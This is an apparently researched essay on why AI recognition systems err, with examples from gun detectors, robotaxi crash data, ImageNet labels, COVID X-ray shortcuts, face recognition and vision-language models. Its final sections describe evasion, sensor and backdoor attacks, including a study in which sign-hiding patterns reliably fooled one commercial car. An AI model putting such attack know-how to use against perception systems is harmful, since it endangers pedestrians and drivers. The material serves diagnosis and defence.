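To keep false alarms to one a year, the software would need an error rate of about 1 in 45 billion frames. Demonstrating this by the rule of three would take three school years without a false alarm anywhere in the district. In practice, false alarms come in clusters. If most of them came from one camera that faces an umbrella stand, the district could remove all of those by moving the camera, but the overall error rate doesn't show which camera they came from.

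Vendors seldom publish rates of this kind. ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection software and has its own staff check each detection, gives counts instead. An executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients nationwide so far in 2026. The company says that more than 160 of those alerts led police to apprehend someone, though not necessarily to make an arrest.

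That is about 4% of the alerts, but some of the other 96% may also have been correct, because someone with a real gun may leave before the police arrive or may have a legal right to carry it. Police may also apprehend someone who is holding a toy, so an apprehension doesn't prove that the alert was correct. A buyer can learn from the two numbers that ZeroEyes sends out more than ten alerts a day and that most of them end without an apprehension, which gives some idea of the work the system creates for schools and police.

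The counts don't give the software's false-alarm rate, because ZeroEyes staff discard the detections they judge harmless before sending alerts. Intel describes ZeroEyes as analysing over three billion images a day. If that is still true, the company sends roughly one alert for every 200 million images after this filtering. At another vendor, Omnilert, staff dismissed 96% of the objects that its software flagged in Baltimore County, Matthews reports. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required anyone to notify the police, although some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

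We also don't know how many of the 4,000 alerts concerned real guns. In January, ZeroEyes (2026) announced that it had passed 1,000 "verified alerts of confirmed gun detections" since 2023. A company spokesperson told the science magazine Undark that the 1,000 included fake guns (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). Because the business was growing, we can't divide one count by the other to find the share of correct alerts.

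A count of alerts also leaves out every miss. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed another student. The company told Undark that the gun never came into view of a camera running the software. Estimating how often a system misses guns requires knowing how many guns were present, but schools generally learn of a missed gun only if somebody finds it or fires it.

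### The case for judging by results

None of these problems proves that buyers and regulators should care more about the causes of errors than about results. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that in medicine, careful tests of a system's accuracy matter more than explanations of how it works.

People expect experts to give reasons, and in some fields experts can. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load because engineers understand the relevant physics well. London argues that medical knowledge is rarely so complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. In such cases, doctors have better evidence that a treatment works than for any theory of why.

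London also points out that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and surrounding tissue, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually disproved this theory. He argues that if doctors reject an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one that they can understand, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that other benefits make up for these harms.

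London's opponents often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the hospital records, but only because doctors usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely go without intensive care might have sent home asthmatics who needed it. London answers that the model correctly predicted what it had data on, which was who dies under normal care. He thinks hospitals should state exactly which decision a model supports, test it for that decision and use it for nothing else.

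The example doesn't fully support him, though. Accuracy figures would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions about asthmatics were accurate. To test the model for the other decision, doctors would have had to withhold intensive care from some asthmatics, which no hospital should do. Someone had to notice the odd result and find its cause.

Still, much of London's argument is compatible with looking for root causes. He objects to rules that demand an interpretable model, one whose workings people can follow, even if it is less accurate. Engineers can discover that a detector fails at dusk by photographing the same scene in different light, without interpreting the model's numbers or giving up any accuracy. London also wants developers to look for the limits outside which a system stops being reliable, which is close to the search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448. He wants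 hospitals to audit their systems again as clinical conditions change. Repeat audits matter more for software than for aspirin, whose molecule stays the same, because a company can replace a model overnight.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and takes a middle position. It argues against medical systems that act autonomously when their workings can't be explained, but not against all medical AI whose workings can't be explained.

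### What the robotaxi figures show

Robotaxis are probably the best example of judging a system by its results. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected over the same distance at the human rate.

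Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and other researchers can download the data. It uses human crash rates from the areas where its cars drive, and gives more weight to the parts of a city the cars visit most. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

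*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a smaller but still large difference. Robotaxi companies report many scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

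The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a crash that people would report to the police. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's own figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, so the ranking of the cities depends on which crashes are counted.

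The average human driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo also does well against a stricter one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

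These results don't depend on explaining any recognition errors. They reflect the performance of the whole system, including the effects of weaknesses that Waymo's engineers have never discovered. The cars may well have many such weaknesses, but on the evidence so far, pedestrians in these cities are much less likely to be hurt by a Waymo than by a human driver covering the same distance. Diagnosing every error could not establish how the two risks compare.

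### When results are enough

This kind of evidence works well if the system has had enough exposure, conditions stay much the same and the company doesn't change the software in ways that matter.

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare injury crashes, of which it has had roughly 180. It leaves out fatal crashes as a separate category because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Other companies' records support even fewer comparisons because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that a count of crashes can't replace a rate because a company that drives more miles or serves harder streets has more opportunities to crash.

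Conditions are less stable than the totals suggest. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers only cities with no appreciable snow. In July 2026, Waymo said it was preparing to run driverless cars in Denver, where it snows, and in three other new cities. It had also begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board, and in August it announced driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. The existing crash rates give some reason for confidence in these new conditions, but they don't measure performance in them. Even in the current cities, Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. The dusk example shows how much a different mix of conditions can matter.

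Waymo also changes its software, and its totals combine crashes from all the versions it has used without a driver. This is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of the service, but the totals are little help in judging an update installed yesterday. From the end of March to the end of June, Waymo drove about 4 million miles a week. If a bad update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the expected number would rise from about three a week to about five, and analysts would need several weeks to distinguish this from chance.

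A rise in serious crashes would take longer to detect. Waymo has had about three in 271 million miles. An update that made them ten times as common would cause one roughly every two weeks, and the rate would still be only about half that of human drivers. If the company waited for the statistics to show the change, people would be badly hurt in the meantime. It would do better to examine the first such crash closely and find out whether the update caused it.

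Before releasing each new version, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using tests and acceptance criteria that are separate from the crash comparison, and brings the evidence together in a safety case. It uses the crash rates afterwards to check whether that process worked.

School gun detection is much further from meeting these conditions. Schools record many hours of video but very few shootings, no independent body publishes rates of missed guns, and each new school has different cameras, lighting and corridors. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied the technology, told Undark that the algorithms work well in scientific tests but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. Because nobody has measured real-world results, a school can't appeal to them as Waymo can.

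## What causes recognition errors when nobody is attacking?

A school's gun detector might keep mistaking umbrellas for rifles. Better cameras would help if blurred images cause the errors, but not if the developers trained the model on too few images of umbrellas. Without an attack, errors can come from the question the model has to answer, the labels, the training data, the trained model, the camera and the scene, or changes after deployment. Each cause tends to produce its own pattern of errors.

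### Questions without a clear answer

A classifier has to pick one of its categories even if none fits. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. Its usual version has 1,000 categories. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph labelled "syringe" that also shows a chinchilla. ImageNet has no chinchilla category, and the model predicted "hamster".

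Categories can also overlap. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tusker", which means any animal with tusks and so includes African elephants that have them. If a photograph of such an elephant is labelled with only one of the two categories, a model that picks the other is marked wrong for a correct answer. About a fifth of ImageNet photographs also show objects from more than one category, such as an ox in front of a barn.

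A gun detector can make errors because its developers never decided whether a realistic toy should raise an alarm. Some of the people labelling the images will then mark toys as guns and others won't. The typical sign of this problem is that careful reviewers disagree about the right answer. More images of toys won't fix it, so the developers have to define the gun category, add a category for toys, or let the model output "none of these".

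### Wrong labels

A wrong label in the training data trains the model to give a wrong answer, and one in the test data makes a correct answer count as an error. For example, if the person labelling a test image taken at dusk overlooked a pedestrian, the test counts a correct detection of her as a false alarm.

Vasudevan and colleagues measured how common this is by checking a model's errors by hand. They ran ViT-3B, a large classifier, on 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which experts had already recorded additional acceptable labels. The model gave 676 answers that counted as wrong. Five reviewers examined these answers, discussed the cases they disagreed on and took a majority vote.

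The reviewers concluded that 298 of the 676 answers, or 44%, were correct, unclear or the result of a faulty label. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right. After all the corrections, the same model's measured accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

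The review could only raise the score, because the panel looked only at answers that disagreed with the labels. If a photograph of a fly is labeled "bee" and the model also answers "bee", the wrong answer counts as correct and the panel doesn't review it.

Conflicting labels do not always reduce accuracy much. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 test photographs that also appeared in the training set, each with a different label there. They removed the duplicates and retrained the model, but its overall accuracy did not improve. One reason may be that about two-thirds of the training labels they could check were also acceptable for the picture.

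When many of a model's "errors" look right to a careful reviewer, that suggests a labelling problem. The remedy is to write clearer labelling instructions, have several people label the difficult images and correct the test set before changing the model. An engineer who skipped this step with ViT-3B might have collected new training images to fix hundreds of predictions that were already correct.

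### The errors that remained

The panel sorted the other 378 errors into four types. In most, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. Others, like the chinchilla, involved something that has no ImageNet category but resembles something that does. In a third group, the surroundings seem to have caused the error. For example, the model answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The rest involved unusual examples of their category, such as a stove that looked like a laundry hamper.

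The reviewers also called an error "major" if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as when the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. They then repeated the review with a slightly more accurate model called Greedy Soups.

| | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left after review | 378 | 249 |
| Confusion of similar categories | 64.0% | 69.1% |
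| Similar object with no category of its own | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Misled by surroundings | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Unusual example of its category | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Major errors | 40.7% | 35.7% |

The difference between ViT-3B and Greedy Soups in the share of major errors is small enough to be due to chance. But the percentages apply to different totals, and work out to about 154 major errors for ViT-3B and 89 for Greedy Soups. For safety, the number of major errors matters more than their share.

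Two models are too few to reveal a trend, and a panel can't review thousands of errors for every new model. Peychev and colleagues therefore wrote a program to sort the errors, and applied it to 962 models. It first discards errors that come from overlapping categories or missing labels. It then checks whether the model's answer and the correct label belong to the same group of similar categories, such as brass instruments. If they don't, it looks for a similar object outside ImageNet's categories, then for an unusual example, and finally for a pair of things that often appear together, such as ski masks and skis. It counts any remaining error as a severe failure.

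More accurate models had a smaller share of severe errors among their mistakes. For photographs of manufactured objects, this share fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed roughly 93%. Models trained on larger collections also tended to make fewer severe errors than other models with the same accuracy.

This is good news, but "severe" here means only that the program found no milder explanation. A model that reports skis because the image shows a ski mask and mountains has not made a severe error by this definition, even though the same kind of mistake could be dangerous in a car. The program is also weakest on errors of this kind. When Peychev and colleagues compared its results for ViT-3B with the human panel's, the two agreed on 73% of the errors the program could explain. But the panel attributed 52 errors to misleading surroundings, and the program put only seven of those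 in that category.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have overtaken the ones they tested. They also sort errors by appearance, which is only a first step towards finding their causes. A model might confuse two breeds of dog because the photograph is blurred, because it saw few examples of one breed, or because someone mixed up the breeds when labelling the training images.

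### Gaps and shortcuts in the training data

A gap in the training data, such as the missing deer, causes an unusually high error rate on one slice of the data. The obvious remedy is to collect more images for that slice.

Some gaps in training data are combinations of object, pose and place that nobody would think to list. ViT-3B mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the ten training images the model represented most similarly all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. They found no other hammer in that position in the test images. The training data may have contained plenty of hammers but few or none in that pose and place.

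This example is close to a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Training makes a model's outputs agree with the labels, regardless of which cue produces the agreement. If nearly every upright tool in a garden is a shovel, the upright position and the grass help the model get the right answer, but they can cause an error when the tool is a hammer.

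### The X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the way the teams had collected their images had led the models to learn something other than signs of the disease.

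DeGrave and colleagues copied the procedure. They took 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from a public collection assembled largely from figures in scientific papers. For patients without the disease, they used 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so a model could get a perfect score without learning anything about lungs, by recognising the source.

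The models did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Performance also dropped when the researchers trained models on the Spanish images and tested them on the first set. The positive and negative Spanish images still came from separate collections, even though they all came from one region, which the researchers had expected to make the data safer.

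The researchers tested some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals, so the choice of model was an unlikely explanation. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two sets. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show visible signs of disease, but the Spanish hospitals had used laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive while the X-ray looks normal. The drop remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

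To find the shortcuts, researchers mapped the areas that most influenced each result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. These letters had a different style in each source.

Such maps can mislead, so the team checked them by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image. The models then rated the negative image as more likely to show COVID-19 than before, and the positive image as less likely. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of disease, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

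A model that performs well on its own sources and badly elsewhere has probably learned a shortcut. But good results at a second hospital don't prove that a model has learned to recognise disease, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, if men catch the disease more often in both places, a model can gain accuracy in both by recognising a patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues showed that such models can detect sex reliably in both sets of images.

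Collecting more images from the same sources would not have fixed the problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data does not necessarily help against shortcuts, while less biased and more accurately annotated data can. Here, that means taking positive and negative X-rays at the same hospitals, with the same machines and the same processing. DeGrave and colleagues also suggest changing the task so that the model rates how much visible evidence of COVID-19 an X-ray contains.

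Developers can check for some shortcuts before they train a medical model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models that each test for one kind of irrelevant cue. If such a model can separate positive from negative images using sharpness alone, any other model could do the same. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as the style of the lettering in the images.

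The X-ray models probably did not misdiagnose many patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the models was installed in several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for more than research.

### The model itself

Two models trained on the same images can make different errors because developers also choose each model's size, structure and input resolution. Any of these choices can prevent a model from using information that the data contain. Suppose a detector shrinks each frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels across to save time. A distant pedestrian who is 30 pixels tall in the original is only 10 pixels tall after shrinking. The detector will then miss small figures in good light as well as bad, and training it on more dusk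 images will do little to help. The engineers could feed it larger images or run it separately on the part of each frame that shows the distant road.

Comparing several models can show whether an error comes from one model or from the task. Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, trained six models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. All six confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks, in both directions, which the researchers attribute to similar shapes. Confusion between ships and planes varied from model to model, and they suspected that the background caused it. In two pictures of ships that one model had called planes, they blacked out the parts of the background that most influenced the result, and the model then classified both correctly. Two pictures are weak evidence, and a statistical test failed to distinguish the two kinds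 of error.

The ImageNet models also made different errors. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's errors but gave apparently wrong answers on 170 images that ViT-3B had got right, though the reviewers later accepted some of those answers. Combining models or choosing a different one may help when they disagree this much. If they all fail on the same images, the cause is more likely to be the categories, the data or the pictures, although models of similar design may also share a weakness.

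### The camera and the scene

Sometimes the image lacks the information the model needs because of low light, glare, motion blur, dirt on the lens or an obstruction such as a parked van. These errors tend to cluster by camera, time of day or weather more than by object category.

Engineers can check quickly by showing the same frame to people. If nobody can find the pedestrian, retraining is unlikely to help, and the car needs better headlights, a different exposure setting, a second sensor such as radar, or a narrower operational design domain. The check is imperfect because a model may detect differences in brightness too faint for people to notice, and a person may guess from context that someone is standing behind the van.

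Face recognition shows why errors caused by the picture are worth distinguishing from errors caused by the model. The software can miss a match between two photographs of the same person, or make a false match between two different people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests software from many developers on the same large sets of photographs. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, reports results for 189 algorithms and more than 18 million images.

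False-match rates differed most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men, but the difference was smaller. The gaps appeared even with good photographs, so poor image quality can't be the main explanation. Several algorithms developed in China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. NIST did not test this directly, because developers submit finished software without sharing their training data.

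Rates of missed matches usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three, and they depended more on the photographs. With police mugshots, the software missed Asian and American Indian people more often than white or Black people. With lower-quality pictures from border crossings, it generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. One likely reason is underexposure, which removes detail from darker faces. NIST's later work on demographic differences also treats missed matches largely as a photography problem and false matches as a problem for developers to solve.

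A border agency that sees too many missed matches could therefore start by improving its lighting and adjusting the height of its cameras. Better lighting would do much less to reduce false matches between two clear photographs. To reduce those, the agency needs software that distinguishes the faces better, or a higher match threshold, which British police chiefs briefly tried.

### Changes after deployment

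A recognition system can start making errors without any change to its model if the images it receives in use begin to differ from those it was built on. This difference is called distribution shift. It can arise when a hospital buys a new scanner, electric scooters become common in a city, or a robotaxi company expands to a place where it snows. The change can also be small and local, such as when a cleaner knocks a school camera so that it faces a window.

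The date when errors increased is often the best clue to their cause. Suppose a hospital's software misses 10% of tumours until March and 16% afterwards. If the rise affects only images from a scanner installed in March, the scanner or its settings are the most likely causes. If it affects every scanner, the hospital should check whether the vendor updated the software or the mix of patients changed. A gradual rise could come from a camera lens getting dirty, and a rise that returns every winter is probably related to light or weather.

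The remedy may be as simple as cleaning the lens or restoring the old settings. Retraining the model on images from a badly adjusted scanner would fit it to the fault, and its performance could drop again when a technician corrects the scanner. To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs dated records of every change to the equipment and software. It also needs to find out which tumours the software missed, which may take months.

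### Newer models that answer questions about images

Many current systems use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They can answer questions about things their developers never listed as categories, so the lack of a chinchilla category is less of a problem. They still make basic errors about what is in front of the camera.

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested vision language models on pictures of a car's interior. Both work at BMW, and two of the five systems were BMW prototypes. The pictures came from 3D graphics software, so they knew what each one contained. They asked each system about the driver, the seat belt, phones, luggage and any child seat. A search program then kept altering the scenes to find ones that produced more errors.

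Even in randomly generated scenes, the lighter BMW prototype gave at least one wrong answer 30% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat did so 72% of the time. The search raised these figures to 62% and 88%. Both prototypes and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash most often got the direction of the child seat wrong, at rates of up to 45%. GPT-5-Chat most often mistook a happy driver for a serious one, and its second most frequent error was the direction of the child seat. The researchers left the fifth system out of this analysis because it failed so often.

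A car that relied on such an answer to decide whether to switch off the front airbag could injure a baby in a rear-facing seat. But the search deliberately targeted difficult scenes, so its results don't measure how often the error would happen on the road. The team rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby, to check that the graphics had not caused the errors. In 89% of the comparisons, the lighter prototype was either right about a detail in both the rendered and real scenes or wrong about it in both.

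Some of the errors have plausible explanations. The front seats partly hid luggage in the back, and a black seat belt is hard to see against a black shirt. Both causes lie in the scene, and a second camera might make the luggage visible. The error about which way the child seat faced is harder to explain. Engineers could give the model a close-up of the seat to test whether it failed because the seat was small in the picture. If the model still got the direction wrong, they might check how often its training data describe which way a seat faces.

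A much larger study found that models have trouble with direction in general. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, put 522 questions about photographs and videos to 25 models. The questions concern things that people work out at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, 53.6%. The researchers then assigned a primary cause to each of 8,573 failures by 24 of the models. The six most common were:

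| Primary cause | All failures | Photographs | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive clue | 21.3% | 15.2% | 28.1% |
| Misidentified an object, a person or a role | 19.9% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Misread which way something faces | 12.0% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in depth | 9.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 7.9% | 3.8% | 12.4% |

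Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the failures to misreading what the picture shows and 41% to missing what it only implies. Just 5% came from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct observations. These shares may not apply to ordinary recognition, because they rejected any question that a close-up of the relevant spot would have answered.

Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models tested, labelled the causes of the errors. It was given the question, the correct answer and the wrong answer, but apparently not the picture, so it could identify a wrong direction but not whether the object was blurred or half hidden. Guo and colleagues also report that when at least five models failed on a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same cause. This may mean current models share weaknesses, but the labelling model was also given the same question and correct answer each time, which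 could have led it to the same label.

An experiment in the same study gives better evidence about causes. The researchers let four of the models use software tools to crop and enlarge the pictures. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, and failures from a missed clue fell from 154 to 110. Failures from mistaking overlap for alignment in depth hardly changed, from 102 to 101. Closer inspection evidently helps with details a model overlooked, but enlarging a flat picture doesn't reveal how far apart two objects are.

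### Why one error often has several causes

All of these percentages depend on the rule used to assign each error a single cause. Peychev and colleagues' program picks the least severe explanation that fits, while Claude Opus 5 had to name one primary cause.

The pedestrian at dusk shows what such a rule leaves out. Suppose the detector would score her 0.9 in good conditions, and that the poor light, her dark coat and the van in front of her each lower the score by 0.15. (Real scores rarely add up so neatly.) Her score is then 0.45, just below the threshold of 0.5, so the software doesn't detect her. Without any one of the three conditions, the score would be 0.6 and the car would brake. Each condition was necessary for the miss, so asking what percentage of it was due to the coat makes no sense. A threshold of 0.4 would also have prevented the miss, but it would cause more false alarms.

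Engineers therefore have some choice about which cause to treat. They can't control what coats pedestrians wear or where vans park, but they can improve the detector's performance in poor light, which would also help it detect pedestrians who wear other clothes and stand in other places.

If each condition lowers the score by 0.25 instead, she scores 0.15. Removing any one condition raises the score to 0.4, which is still a miss. An engineer who changes one thing at a time would see the detector fail in every test and might conclude that the light, the coat and the van don't matter. To find the cause, the engineer has to test every combination of conditions, which takes 8 tests for three conditions and 1,024 for ten.

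## How do attacks change the diagnosis?

An attacker doesn't need to test every combination of conditions to make a detector fail, because one that causes a failure is enough if the attacker can recreate it at will.

Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 1 sign in 100,000. The cars that use it pass 10 million stop signs a day, so they miss about 100, scattered across the country. Someone then puts a sticker on one sign at a junction that 2,000 of these cars cross daily, and all of them miss the sign. The overall error rate rises from 0.001% to only 0.021%, but at this junction it is 100%. Security engineers therefore have to ask how much skill, money and access an attack requires, as well as how often errors happen by chance.

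### Four ways to attack a recognition system

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, which classifies them by when they happen, what the attacker wants and can control, and how much the attacker knows about the model. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, with the training data or the model itself. The taxonomy also covers attacks that extract private information, but these don't cause recognition errors.

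Evasion attacks on cameras often involve an altered object. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that make face recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else, and have made a classifier misread road signs by putting stickers on them. Such an object has to fool the model from different distances and angles and in different light. An attacker who can edit the image after the camera captures it doesn't have this problem, and can change the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice.

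An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, for example by shining a bright light into a camera or sending false signals to a radar. NIST's index of attacks has no separate entry for this, though it would probably count as evasion if it made the model misclassify something.

Tampered training data are harder to detect by testing. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a chosen pattern to some training images so that the model learns to connect the pattern with a wrong answer. The finished model works normally until the pattern appears in front of the camera, so testing on ordinary images does not reveal the attack. In some versions every label is correct, so reviewing the labels would not reveal it either.

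Real attackers often use much simpler methods than researchers, who usually calculate the most effective change to an image. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers identified 100 deliberate attempts to fool the detector among 4,600 samples it had marked as uncertain. Those attackers had cropped, covered or blurred images. An investigator who looks only for sophisticated patterns could therefore overlook a real attack.

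### Why do tiny changes work?

Researchers disagree about why a change that people can't see can affect a model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

Suppose that the label *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and that a feature *f*(*x*) is a number calculated from the image *x*. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, which means that *f*(*x*) tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within a small limit, to make *y* × *f*(*x*) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. It can keep working on new images as long as nobody tampers with them, whereas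 a shortcut such as the lettering on an X-ray stops working at another hospital.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on pictures from CIFAR-10. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary model put it in a different category of their choice, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the resulting training set looked full of mistakes. They trained a new model from scratch on this set and tested the model on normal pictures with correct labels.

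With new categories chosen at random, the model classified 63.3% of the normal pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A second version replaced each category with the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A model that had learned from this version what dogs look like to people would call real dogs frogs. The model trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the normal pictures correctly, so the tiny alterations must have contained information that also helps to classify real pictures.

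In 2019, the journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues. Preetum Nakkiran produced alterations that fooled one model but taught a new model nothing useful about normal pictures, which suggests that some attacks exploit the quirks of a single model. Gabriel Goh found that patterns visible to people could explain part of the 63.3% accuracy, a problem that the second version of the experiment was meant to avoid. Eric Wallace showed that a model can learn something useful from another model's ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the focus on tiny changes was too narrow, because fog or blur can also disrupt the patterns a model relies on. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never ruled out bugs, and that fixing the bugs would not solve the whole problem.

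The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different repairs. If an attack exploits a quirk of one model, a better design or more training data might remove the weakness without reducing accuracy. If the model relies on non-robust features, more images of the same kind will contain the same patterns, so the developers have to train the model to ignore them. Other companies' models may also have learned those patterns from similar images, in which case a second model would be a poor backup because the same sticker could fool both.

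Vassilev and colleagues mention non-robust features as a possible explanation but don't try to settle the question. One of the few defences they consider promising is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. It usually makes the model less accurate on normal images. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues would predict this loss of accuracy, although other theories might too. A car maker that used adversarial training could make its cars worse at detecting ordinary pedestrians while protecting them against a sticker that an attacker may never use.

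### Do the attacks work on real cars?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. For years afterwards, most researchers tested their attacks on models from universities, and the few who tried a commercial system used a single model of car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from best-selling brands. They reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector, designed the patterns using two publicly available detection models, and attached them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. They drove each car past the signs on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign. Because not every car recognises both signs, there were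 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three attempts. The other two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. But the overall rate understates the risk for the car that failed. One of the two attacks that always fooled it had worked only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

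Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the low success rate. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To create a false sign, the attack needs to work only once. If an attack fools the model with probability *x* at each of *m* independent moments, it hides a sign with probability *x*ᵐ and creates one with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. With five moments, the difference is large:

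| Chance of fooling the model at each moment | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they don't know why that car was so much more vulnerable or why only its stop-sign function failed.

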